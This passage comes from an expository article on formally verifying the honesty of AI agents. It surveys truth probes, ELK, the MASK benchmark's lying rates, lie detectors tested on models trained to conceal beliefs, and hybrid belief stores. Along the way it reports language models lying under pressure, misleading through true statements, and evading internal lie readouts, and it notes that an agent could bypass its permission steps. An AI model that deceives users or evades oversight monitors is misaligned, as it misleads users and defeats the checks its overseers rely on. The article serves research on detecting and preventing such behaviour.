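A method like that of Hosseini and colleagues could check this for a neural agent, given a model of the sensor. In both cases, we can define numerically what makes the statement true. Nobody knows how to do that for most statements a language model generates, such as "this medicine is safe for children".

For honesty, the specification has to refer to the agent's beliefs. The logic itself is not the obstacle. Hosseini and colleagues limit their specifications to the environment, but they point out that it would be trivial to include the agent's memory. Suppose the seventh number in the tank agent's memory, h₇, is positive exactly when the agent believes the tank is full. Honesty for that message would then be

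□(message = full → h₇ > 0)

This is another linear inequality, and existing tools could try to prove it. But we don't have the belief mapping, because training gives us no reason to think that h₇ > 0 means the agent believes "full".

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a report on research priorities in AI safety, uses "validation" to mean checking that a specification meets people's needs. To validate the formula above, researchers would need evidence about what h₇ represents. Several groups are looking for this kind of evidence in the activations of language models.

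Without it, a vendor could again pick a mapping that makes its agent pass. For example, the vendor could define the agent as believing "full" whenever its activations are about to produce the message "full", and likewise for "not full". Every message would then match a belief, and a verifier could prove any network honest, including one that has learned to behave exactly like the faulty tank agent.

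## Do language models contain beliefs that a verifier could point to?

A language model's activations carry a lot of information about the world, but that doesn't make them beliefs. As Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?*, tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow has no beliefs. Before a verifier writes a condition like h₇ > 0 into a specification of honesty, someone has to show that the condition marks a belief and doesn't merely carry information.

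Hofweber and colleagues doubt that a model trained only to predict text has beliefs at all. Any false belief is defective, but a false internal state in such a model is defective only if it makes the predictions worse. If people often write that goldfish have a three-second memory, a state that represents this myth as true helps the model predict text, so it is not defective. But developers usually train chatbots further, and may reward answers that human raters judge to be truthful. Hofweber and colleagues think such rewards can make truth part of what the internal states are for, and so turn some of them into beliefs.

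### Four standards for an internal belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) judge an internal state by what it does, whatever the model was trained for. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but they still came to track the truth in some areas because it was useful. A model trained to predict text might come to track the truth for the same reason. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a state a belief, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. The last column of the table gives something that could meet the standard without being a belief.

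| Standard | Requirement | Test | What else could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | Read the state for settled facts, such as "Paris is in France", and count the errors | A record of which sentences are true and easy to check online |
| Coherence | Readings for related sentences fit together | Compare "A is to the left of B" with "B is to the right of A", and a sentence with its negation | A record of what most Westerners believe |
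| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works for every topic | Develop the reading method on cities and try it on plants | A record of what textbooks assert |
| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | Change the state and see whether the output changes to match | A decision to answer "true" |

One way to test whether a model uses an internal state is to ask it whether "Paris is in France" is true, then alter its activations so that the supposed belief changes from true to false. If the model becomes less likely to answer "true", it was using the altered state. But a state that only prepares the answer "true" would also pass this test. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest altering the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and asking the model what to take for a walk in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper, the state looks much more like a belief, because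 it affects a decision about a different question.

It is still difficult to test whether a model uses a belief, because what it does with the belief depends on its goals. True beliefs are useful to a model whether its goal is to inform people or to deceive them, but it will say different things in each case. A verifier who doesn't know the goal can't predict how changing a belief should change the output.

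These standards make it harder for the vendor to define the tank agent's belief as whatever it is about to say. The faulty version is about to say "not full" whenever its sensor reads "full", so the supposed belief would usually be wrong and fail the accuracy test. But an agent that lied only once a month would easily pass that test, so the verifier has to include situations in which the agent has a reason to lie.

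Language models may not have a single state that meets all four standards. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative phrasings, which Herrmann and Levinstein treat as weak evidence against uniformity. If no state meets the standards, they think describing the models as having beliefs would not be very useful.

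### How a probe is trained

The usual way to look for such a state is to train a probe. Researchers collect statements, label each one true or false, feed them to the language model, and record the activations in one of its later layers at the last word of each statement. The last word is the best place to look because information in these models moves only forwards through a text, so the activations at earlier words can't reflect the whole statement.

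The probe receives these activations but not the words. A simple linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe's weights, but not the language model, so that this number is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on 6,084 statements about six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to check that it had learned more than facts about one subject. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), using Meta's language model LLaMA 30B, and added a seventh set of statements. Their probes classified between 69% and 97% of the statements correctly, depending on the topic and layer.

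Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated statements. The probes had been right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, but they were right only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored roughly 18%, so that mistake doesn't fully explain what these probes had learned. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained new probes, adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but these were still right only 53% to 60% of the time.

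More varied training statements would probably help, but people can only label statements whose truth they can settle. The true statements among these are also commonly believed and verifiable, so a probe that detects "true and commonly believed" or "true and verifiable" instead of "true" still gets every label right. A verifier would most want to use the probe on statements that are true but not commonly believed or not verifiable, for example when a model has found out something that people don't know.

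A perfectly accurate probe can also fail to read the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about stock prices. The forecaster makes accurate predictions by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those predictions or use them when he buys stocks. Similarly, if a tank agent stores the opposite of every sensor reading, a probe trained to be accurate will learn to reverse whatever is stored, whether or not the agent believes the reversed sentence.

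### Searching for beliefs without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on coherence instead. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect the last word. It then trains a probe to make the following quantity, averaged over all questions, as small as possible:

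[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

Here p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's outputs for the two texts. The expression in square brackets is 0 when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a sentence and its negation should. Without the minimum, a probe could satisfy this condition by outputting 0.5 for everything.

If the probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the total is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. Two outputs of 0.5 give a worse total, 0 + 0.5² = 0.25. Outputs of 1 and 0 give the best possible total, 0, and so do outputs of 0 and 1, because the formula doesn't include the correct answers. Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever of the two labellings was better, so even a useless probe would score at least 50%.

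CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers, corrected for any general preference for one answer, were right 67.2% of the time. Another test used prompts that began with a series of wrong answers. These prompts lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model changed little, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that CCS could find correct information inside a model even when the model's output was wrong.

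Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on simple sentences and their negations. The probes scored almost perfectly on CCS's training objective, but were only 50% to 57% accurate at telling true sentences from false ones. In the last layer, they gave an average score of 0.968 to sentences without a negation and 0.035 to sentences with one. The probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not", even though the subtraction step was supposed to hide it.

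Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the formula can't distinguish knowledge from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Choose any such property, let h be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest, and set p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The formula becomes

[h − h]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

which is the best possible score. This doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could represent it. It does mean that a good score on the formula is no reason to think that the probe has found knowledge.

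Their experiments showed that the problem also occurs in practice. They used prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the accuracy of CCS on the reviews dropped to chance. In many of the training runs, which differed only in the random numbers from which training started, the probe identified with 100% accuracy which word the prompt contained.

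In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her opinion of the review, which was randomly chosen to be positive or negative. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, as did two other methods that work without labels. The activations contained information about both, but Alice's opinion was more prominent.

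### A reporter that gives the human answer

The people who label the training data can play the same role as Alice. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so the diamond still appears to be there. To predict that video correctly, the AI has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computations.

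The developers therefore train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses those computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts what the AI has worked out into human terms, while a human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video.

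The tank agent could have the same problem. In this table, an operator sees a display that reads "full" in every row:

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tank is full | "Full" | "Full" | Yes |
| The tank is half empty and a fault light is on | "Not full" | "Not full" | Yes |
| The tank is half empty and there is no sign of a fault | "Not full" | "Full" | No |

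Both reporters fit the training data perfectly, so nothing in the data favours the translator. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces those mistakes. The ratings that Hofweber and colleagues hope will give a model's states the goal of truth have the same problem, because raters can reward only what looks true to them.

The human simulator would also do well on three of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards. It reports what people would conclude, which is accurate on the questions they can check, about as coherent as their own beliefs, and available for every topic. Only the fourth standard, use, might detect it, by showing that the AI predicts the video from something other than those conclusions.

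The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the problem, and *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This is the belief mapping again, except that nobody wrote the AI's side of it. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses a later proposal to recognise a human simulator by the description of human reasoning it must contain. Researchers could test whether another model can use the reporter's activations to predict what people will do. Yoshua Bengio's partial answer is to change how the AI is trained.

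### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for an internal representation of a belief at all. People ascribed beliefs to each other long before they could scan brains. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) take this approach to language models, treating belief as a consistent pattern in a model's outputs. To test coherence, for example, they ask a model whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird and whether blackbirds have wings. If the model answers yes to the first two questions, its beliefs count as coherent only if it also answers yes to the third. The models they tested often passed, though Ward and colleagues warn that such questions give only a narrow view of a model's beliefs.

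On this view, two programs that behave identically have the same beliefs, even if one of them stores everything in reverse, so the verifier no longer has to decide which stored labels to take literally. Herrmann and Levinstein object that language models offer too little behaviour to infer beliefs from. An economist can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. This objection is weaker for models that operate software and carry out tasks, because an observer can compare what they do with what they say.

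Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use behaviour to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Their test set has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model first receives a prompt that pressures it to give a false answer. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure, one of which is asking the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods.

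The researchers also ask the model about the same statement three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the statement has a yes-or-no answer. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. A second language model identifies the position each answer takes on the statement, and a program compares the results. The model is lying if its answer under pressure contradicts its belief, and inaccurate if its belief is false.

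Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Share of examples in which it lied |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |

Small differences in scores mean little, because the automatic classification matched the researchers' own classification in only 86.4% of the 150 examples they checked by hand. The overall trend across 27 models is clearer. Models trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). A test that only checks whether answers are true would therefore have made the models trained with more computation look more honest.

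The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, including those in which it evades the question or has no consistent belief. A model that invents a statistic without any belief about the true figure isn't lying by this measure, although it breaks the rule that an honest agent states only what it believes. No model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases.

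The benchmark can detect a lie only if the model stops telling it when the pressure is removed. A model that told the same falsehood with or without pressure would count as honest but mistaken. The faulty tank agent would get this result, because it gives the same false answer however the operator asks.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) uses behavioural and internal evidence to measure how deeply a language model believes new facts implanted by different techniques. The behavioural tests check whether the model applies an implanted fact to related problems, such as rough estimates that depend on it through several steps, and whether it maintains the fact when challenged. The internal tests use probes to check whether the model's activations represent the fact in the same way as genuine knowledge.

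Prompting the model or directly editing its internals failed to implant facts deeply. Training it on many generated documents consistent with the fact often worked. But if the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world, the belief was brittle, and the activations differed from those for genuine knowledge. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a belief mapping, because in these cases the evidence from behaviour and activations agreed.

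### Testing probes on models that lie

A probe that identifies true statements may still fail to detect lies. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tested several detectors on two kinds of lying. They instructed 31 models to lie about trivia questions that the models otherwise answered correctly. They also tested 13 models that they had trained to conceal something without being instructed to. One of these 13 models assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine word endings when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

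To evaluate a lie detector, researchers need to know when a model is lying, which requires knowing what it believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might repeat the words without any belief about the sky. Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence of the supposed beliefs in most of the earlier models they surveyed. For their own models, they kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning clearly stated the hidden belief. They admit that this is circular, since showing what a model really believes is already a form of lie detection. The test also can't include lies that leave no trace in any setting.

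The Apollo probe in the table below reads activations while the model is giving its answer. The did-you-lie probe reads them while the model answers the follow-up question "did you lie in the last message?" The third detector uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns show how often a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. All figures are medians or summary values from the paper.

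| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Lie scores higher, instructed | Lie scores higher, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from where the detectors set the threshold between lies and honest answers. The Apollo probe still tends to score the trained models' lies higher than honest answers, but its fixed threshold no longer separates the two. In its original evaluation, the probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated that evaluation and corrected an error in how the code set the threshold, the probe caught 73.2%.

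The best detector for trained lies, another language model that read the written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that lie detectors might be useful as one tool among several, but that none can support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has that goal" with 95% confidence.

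Role-play also makes a model's beliefs harder to identify. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models adopt personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. They tested whether eight existing probes would flag the falsehoods or follow the persona's beliefs. Many of the probes failed, especially at separating correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona. A specification of honesty for a role-playing model has to state whose beliefs count, because the model may represent a conspiracy theory as false while playing a character who sincerely believes it.

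A model can also mislead without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models do this reliably. Even a perfect truth probe would not flag these cases, because the model believes its statement. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that models can also learn to evade a particular internal readout.

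### What a proof about a probe would establish

Suppose researchers have trained a probe q on the activations of a neural tank agent, and q > 0.5 is supposed to mean that the agent believes "full". A verifier could then try to prove

□(message = full → q > 0.5)

The language model is hard to verify because current verifiers can handle only very small transformers. A linear probe adds little to the difficulty, since it only computes a weighted sum of activations. A developer could get the same guarantee more easily by adding a short program that runs the probe before each message and blocks "full" unless q > 0.5. The verifier would then have to check only that program. A MABLE developer can similarly build the sincerity condition into the sending mechanism.

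Either way, the result is that the agent's output agrees with the probe. To conclude that the agent is honest, one also needs

□(q > 0.5 → believes(full))

and this is a claim about what the probe measures. The evidence for it has to come from experiments like those above, which cover particular models, topics and kinds of lie. If the probe has learned to detect what the operator would conclude, the proof shows that the agent says "full" only when the operator would accept it.

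A small error rate in the probe doesn't guarantee a small rate of dishonest messages either. Suppose the agent believes "not full" on 1,000 occasions, and the probe wrongly reads "full" on 50 of them. The agent could send "full" on those 50 occasions and stay silent on the rest. Every message it sent would then be dishonest, even though the proof would still be correct.

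## What can be proved when a language model is joined to an explicit belief store?

A developer who can't find a language model's beliefs can keep explicit beliefs in a separate store. In this hybrid design, a language model turns incoming text into stored statements, ordinary code updates the store and decides what to say, and a language model turns the decision into text. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a model's free-form reasoning "is not a proof" and recommends relying on the code for correctness.

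Suppose the tank agent now reads technicians' notes and answers an operator's questions in full sentences. The table follows one note through the agent.

| Step | Component | Example | What a proof can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the input | Language model | "Gauge on the tank shows full" becomes reads(sensor, full) | The result is well formed, but may not mean what the note means |
| Update the store | Code | Add the statement and its source | Updates follow the chosen revision rules |
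| Choose a reply | Code | Select this statement to answer a question about the tank | The choice follows the program's rules |
| Permit the assertion | Code | Find the statement in the store and permit it | No statement outside the store gets permission |
| Translate the output | Language model | Write a sentence for the operator | Nothing about what the sentence means |

A verifier can also prove that the steps happen in the right order, for example that the agent never sends a sentence before the permission step.

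### The sensor reads full, so the tank is full

The property to prove about the permission step is

□(permits(S) → stored(S))

for every statement S. The proof is short if the code grants permission in only one place, immediately after finding S in the store.

Suppose the operator now asks about the tank. The store contains reads(sensor, full), the code permits that statement, and the language model writes "The tank is full." The proof is still correct because it covers the permitted statement, not the model's sentence. But the store doesn't contain the claim that the tank is full, so the agent has asserted something it doesn't explicitly believe. The agent would believe it implicitly only if the store also contained a rule that the sensor is always right.

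How often the sentence is false depends on the sensor and on how often the tank is full. The sensor from the calibration example reads "full" 95% of the time when the tank is full and 10% of the time when it isn't. With that sensor, the sentence is false after about 10% of "full" readings if the tank is full half the time. If the tank is full a tenth of the time, the sentence is false after 49% of them, whereas "The sensor reads full" would have been true every time in both cases.

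The simplest remedy is to replace the language model in the last step with code that prints a fixed sentence for each permitted statement. Once a person has checked those sentences, the proof covers what the operator reads. This is practical for a tank, but not for an agent that has to discuss any topic.

Another remedy is to let the model write freely and have code check the result. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) does this for the rules that decide who may use which computer resources. Its tool, PolicySummarizer, derives an exact pattern of the permitted requests and has a language model write a simpler one. It then measures how closely the two patterns agree, and shows the simpler one only if the match is close enough. Otherwise it shows the exact pattern. Code can make this comparison because the model writes a pattern rather than an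 English sentence.

### Comparing a sentence with a formula

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks whether a formula written by a language model means the same as an English sentence. It uses a hand-built grammar of English to find the sentence's possible readings, and code converts these into formulas. A sentence can have several readings. For example, "every technician checked a tank" may or may not mean that they all checked the same tank. A solver then checks whether any of the converted readings is logically equivalent to the model's formula. FOL-Proof accepts the model's formula if it finds a match, rejects it if it has compared every reading it can convert and found none, and otherwise abstains.

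In one test, Clark and Katz used 2,000 pairs, each made up of a long sentence and a formula, and half of the formulas contained one deliberate error. FOL-Proof classified every pair correctly. The best language-model judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones. A majority vote of three models rejected only 26.8% of the wrong ones. The judges were small models, so today's strongest models would probably do better.

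Clark and Katz also used FOL-Proof to decide which translations to pass to a symbolic reasoner. The reasoner answered a question only if FOL-Proof had accepted the question and every premise. The table compares this with using the first translation the reasoner could run.

| Benchmark | Correct among answered, no check | Correct among all, no check | Correct among answered, FOL-Proof | Correct among all, FOL-Proof |
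|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 85.2% | 76.5% | 100% | 25.5% |
| RuleTaker | 88.4% | 85.3% | 100% | 70.2% |
| PrOntoQA | 98.6% | 51.1% | 100% | 56.7% |

A tank agent that used this check would rarely store a mistranslated note, but it would have to ignore many notes or ask a person about them. Technicians' notes are also likely to be messier than the sentences in these benchmarks.

The guarantee assumes that people could mean every reading the grammar allows. Clark and Katz found that FOL-Proof accepts "no A is P" as a translation of "some A is not P", a reading the grammar permits but speakers rarely intend. If a technician writes "some tank is not full" and the language model stores "no tank is full", FOL-Proof would accept the translation, and the operator might send a delivery to a full tank.

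FOL-Proof takes only a sentence and a formula, so in principle it could also check the output translation, from logic to text. It should reject the pair "The tank is full" and reads(sensor, full), because no interpretation of the sentence mentions a sensor. When FOL-Proof abstains, the agent could use a fixed sentence instead. Clark and Katz tested only translations from text to logic.

Checking the translation of each sentence separately doesn't reveal what the language model left out. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) points out that a formal description can run without errors and still omit a relevant participant or action, and that a correct planner cannot compensate for the omission. For example, if the model skips the line "gauge under repair", every formula in the store may be a perfect translation of its source sentence even though the repair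 is missing.

A faithful sentence can also mislead. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which tariffs for France will go up 10%. It follows logically that tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%, but readers told this will conclude that other countries might be affected. Similarly, a tank agent that believes "the tank is full" could say "the tank is full or the valve is stuck" and make the operator worry about the valve. Restricting the agent to explicitly stored statements prevents this, but it remains possible if the agent may also express implicit beliefs.

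Chan and colleagues suggest asking a language model which conclusions readers would draw from a sentence, then checking each one with logic. This could catch misleading sentences that a purely logical check would miss, but only if the model correctly predicts what readers would conclude.

### Who updates the store

We can prove properties of the update step only if code performs it. In many recent agents, a language model also rewrites the beliefs. *ABBEL* (2025) describes an agent that makes two model calls per step. The first updates a written summary of its beliefs, and the second uses that summary to choose an action without seeing the full history. In *PABU* (2026), one model maintains a short text of beliefs and acts on it. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) splits the text into separate claims and gives each a probability expressed in words.

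An auditor can read these stores and compare them with the agent's messages, but has no update rule to verify. For example, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an agent, called a "Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster", that stores a probability and summaries of the evidence in fixed fields. The model updates the store by writing a new probability, which the paper says isn't Bayesian inference in any technical sense. Code could still reject any update that makes the stored probabilities incoherent. A verifier could then prove that the store is always coherent, but not that its probabilities fit the evidence.

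*Belief-State Engine* (2026) moves the calculation into code and shows the language model only the resulting probabilities. Suppose the tank is full half the time, its level doesn't change between two readings, and the sensor's errors are independent. If the readings are "full" and then "not full", Bayes' rule gives

P(full) = (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.35

The opposite order gives the same result. A language model that is given the whole history might treat the two orders differently, for instance by giving more weight to the latest reading. If it is given only 0.35, the order can't affect its choice. However, the code needs the sensor's error rates, and nobody has such figures for most of the text an agent reads. The model may also act against the probability it is given. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues,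 2026) discusses how a model's actions can differ from what its beliefs would imply.

The store also has to drop conclusions whose reasons no longer hold. Suppose it contains "the tank is full" because of a sensor reading, and "there is no room for the next delivery" because the tank is full. If a technician then reports that the sensor was jammed, code can follow the recorded reasons and withdraw both statements. A verifier can prove that the code removes every statement that has lost all its recorded reasons.

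The hard part is getting the reasons recorded. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) presents StateGraph, which applies long-established rules for withdrawing conclusions but first has to reconstruct what depends on what from the agent's past interactions. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), the agent records its reasons for each verdict at the time. In the main test, this was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and took 37% fewer verification calls. However, it works only to the extent that the agent records its reasons. If the tank agent never notes that the lack of room depends on the tank being full, it will keep turning deliveries away once the tank is no longer full, without breaking any rule.

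### Language models inside BDI programs

Developers can also add a language model to a BDI program, which already has a belief base. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes two such systems. One of them, NatBDI, stores beliefs as ordinary sentences, and developers write its plans in a restricted form of English. NatBDI treats a plan's guard as true if a neural network judges that it follows from the beliefs.

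This puts a neural network inside the guard test that a BDI verifier relies on. If the network classified "the tank is full" as following from "the sensor reads full", the agent would overstate its evidence before writing anything to the operator. A proof could show that the agent sends "full" only when the network evaluates the guard as true, but not that the evaluation is correct.

The other system, ChatBDI, builds on Jason. If Jason's interpreter still updates the belief base and selects the plans, the usual methods for verifying BDI programs apply to those steps, and only the translations remain unproved.

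### Proving the order of operations

A model checker can treat the language model as a component that might return anything, just as AJPF tries every possible sensor reading. The checker then searches every path through the surrounding code. For the tank agent, it could check that whenever the agent sends a sentence, the store still contains the statement that the code permitted. This check could fail because a new reading could remove the statement while the language model is still writing, as with the BDI plan that connects before it sends.

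Such a proof holds whatever the language model writes, so it remains valid if the developer switches models. It rests on the assumption that the model can affect the store and the operator only through the steps in the diagram the checker searched. An agent that can run arbitrary commands on its computer might violate this assumption by editing the store directly or emailing the operator.

Some systems check the language model's plans in a similar way. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) mentions VeriPlan, which connects a language-model planner to a model checker, and related work that translates written plans into state diagrams and temporal logic before checking them.

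The position paper *Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models* describes an example in which GPT-4o writes a formal model of a car that must never lock its key inside. The first version let the driver leave the key in a locked car. A model checker called PAT found the sequence of steps that led to this, and GPT-4o used that sequence to correct the model, which then passed. The proof applies only to the model GPT-4o wrote, so someone still has to compare that model with the car.

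### When another model does the verifying

Some papers also use "verification" for a language model's judgment of another output, which can be useful but isn't a proof. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025), for example, includes a prompt for a model to judge an answer and finish with "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY".

*Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVER, a method in this category designed to audit an agent's beliefs before the agent acts. A belief here is a conclusion plus the reasoning behind it. The agent first answers a question in four styles, such as starting from assumptions or from evidence. SAVER selects two answers whose reasoning differs in structure. An auditor then checks each for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, circular reasoning and contradictions. The agent repairs only the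 faulty steps, and the auditor checks again, for up to ten rounds.

In one case, the agent had to give an arena's seating capacity. It estimated 3,500 to 4,000 and settled on 3,700. The auditor flagged this as a guess, and the agent replaced it with a figure from a source it could cite.

Yuan and colleagues report these results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several sources:

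| Method | Reasoning with no detected fault | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.43% | 34.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.89% | 38.3% |
| Debate between several agents | 36.74% | 43.1% |
| SAVER without repair | 33.68% | 44.0% |
| SAVER | 81.36% | 43.7% |

SAVER's repairs more than doubled the share of reasoning without detected faults but didn't increase the share of correct answers. The reasoning may still have improved, because an agent can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning. But the evidence for that improvement comes from the same auditing procedure that guided the repairs, and that procedure relies on the underlying language model. If the auditor consistently overlooks a type of fault, SAVER won't repair those faults or count them in the score. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that SAVER doesn't guarantee correctness in high-stakes uses.

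Adding a solver doesn't help if a language model controls the solver's input. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes a system that checks whether a text follows its instructions. In 23 cases it wrongly approved a text because GPT-4.1 had altered the text while passing it to the checker, and the altered version did follow the instructions. Ordinary code could have copied the text without changing it.

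### Whether to verify the conversation or the agent

In *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) argue that agents based on language models lack the structure that made older agents verifiable. A BDI agent has explicit beliefs and intentions, and formal dialogue systems have rules for what each participant may say next. A language model has neither, so even if it has followed a protocol so far, nothing ensures that it will on the next turn.

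They propose building the missing structure from the conversation. A verification agent questions the language model, or observes it talking to a person, and translates its statements into logic. It then checks whether they contradict each other, the rules of the dialogue or a list of required properties. For example, the tank agent might say that the tank is full if the sensor reads full, and that deliveries must stop if the tank is full. Together, these statements imply that a full reading is enough to stop deliveries. If a required property is that a sensor reading alone must never be enough, the check fails.

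This tests consistency rather than honesty, like Singh's rule that a seller must quote every buyer the same price. Nieves and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need a reliable way to translate real conversations into formal states.

*Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models* argues for building formal methods around the model. The paper agrees that language models are hard to verify directly, because their outputs vary, they have too many possible inputs to check, and formal specifications can't capture everything people want from language. It therefore proposes using solvers, model checkers and theorem provers to check the model's outputs, and monitors to compare its behaviour with formal rules while it runs.

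The paper accepts that the model may make mistakes when translating a problem for the solver, and suggests having several models criticise each other's translations. Clark and Katz's majority vote gives some reason to doubt that this is enough, though voting isn't the same as debating. Yuan and colleagues object that answers from language models often share a hidden assumption, so agreement between them is weak evidence. The paper's other suggestions, automatic tests and feedback from the solver, are more promising when someone has written down what must not happen, as with the car key.

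The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since neither relies on verifying the language model itself. An explicit store supplies the beliefs that Nieves and colleagues say are missing, provided that every message must pass through the permission step. The store also makes translation easier for the verifier, because a hybrid agent's developer can limit the agent to sentences that a tool like FOL-Proof can handle. Without that limit, a verifier checking a conversation has to interpret everything the agent says.

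## Can a system be trained so that its answers are its beliefs?

A hybrid agent keeps its beliefs in a separate store because nobody can reliably find them in a language model. Another option is to train a network whose only output is the probability that a statement is true, and to ensure that only evidence influences that output. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing such a design, called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the mathematics behind it and argues that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

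The core of the design is the predictor, Q, which takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its probability that y is true given x. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and Q returns 0.05.

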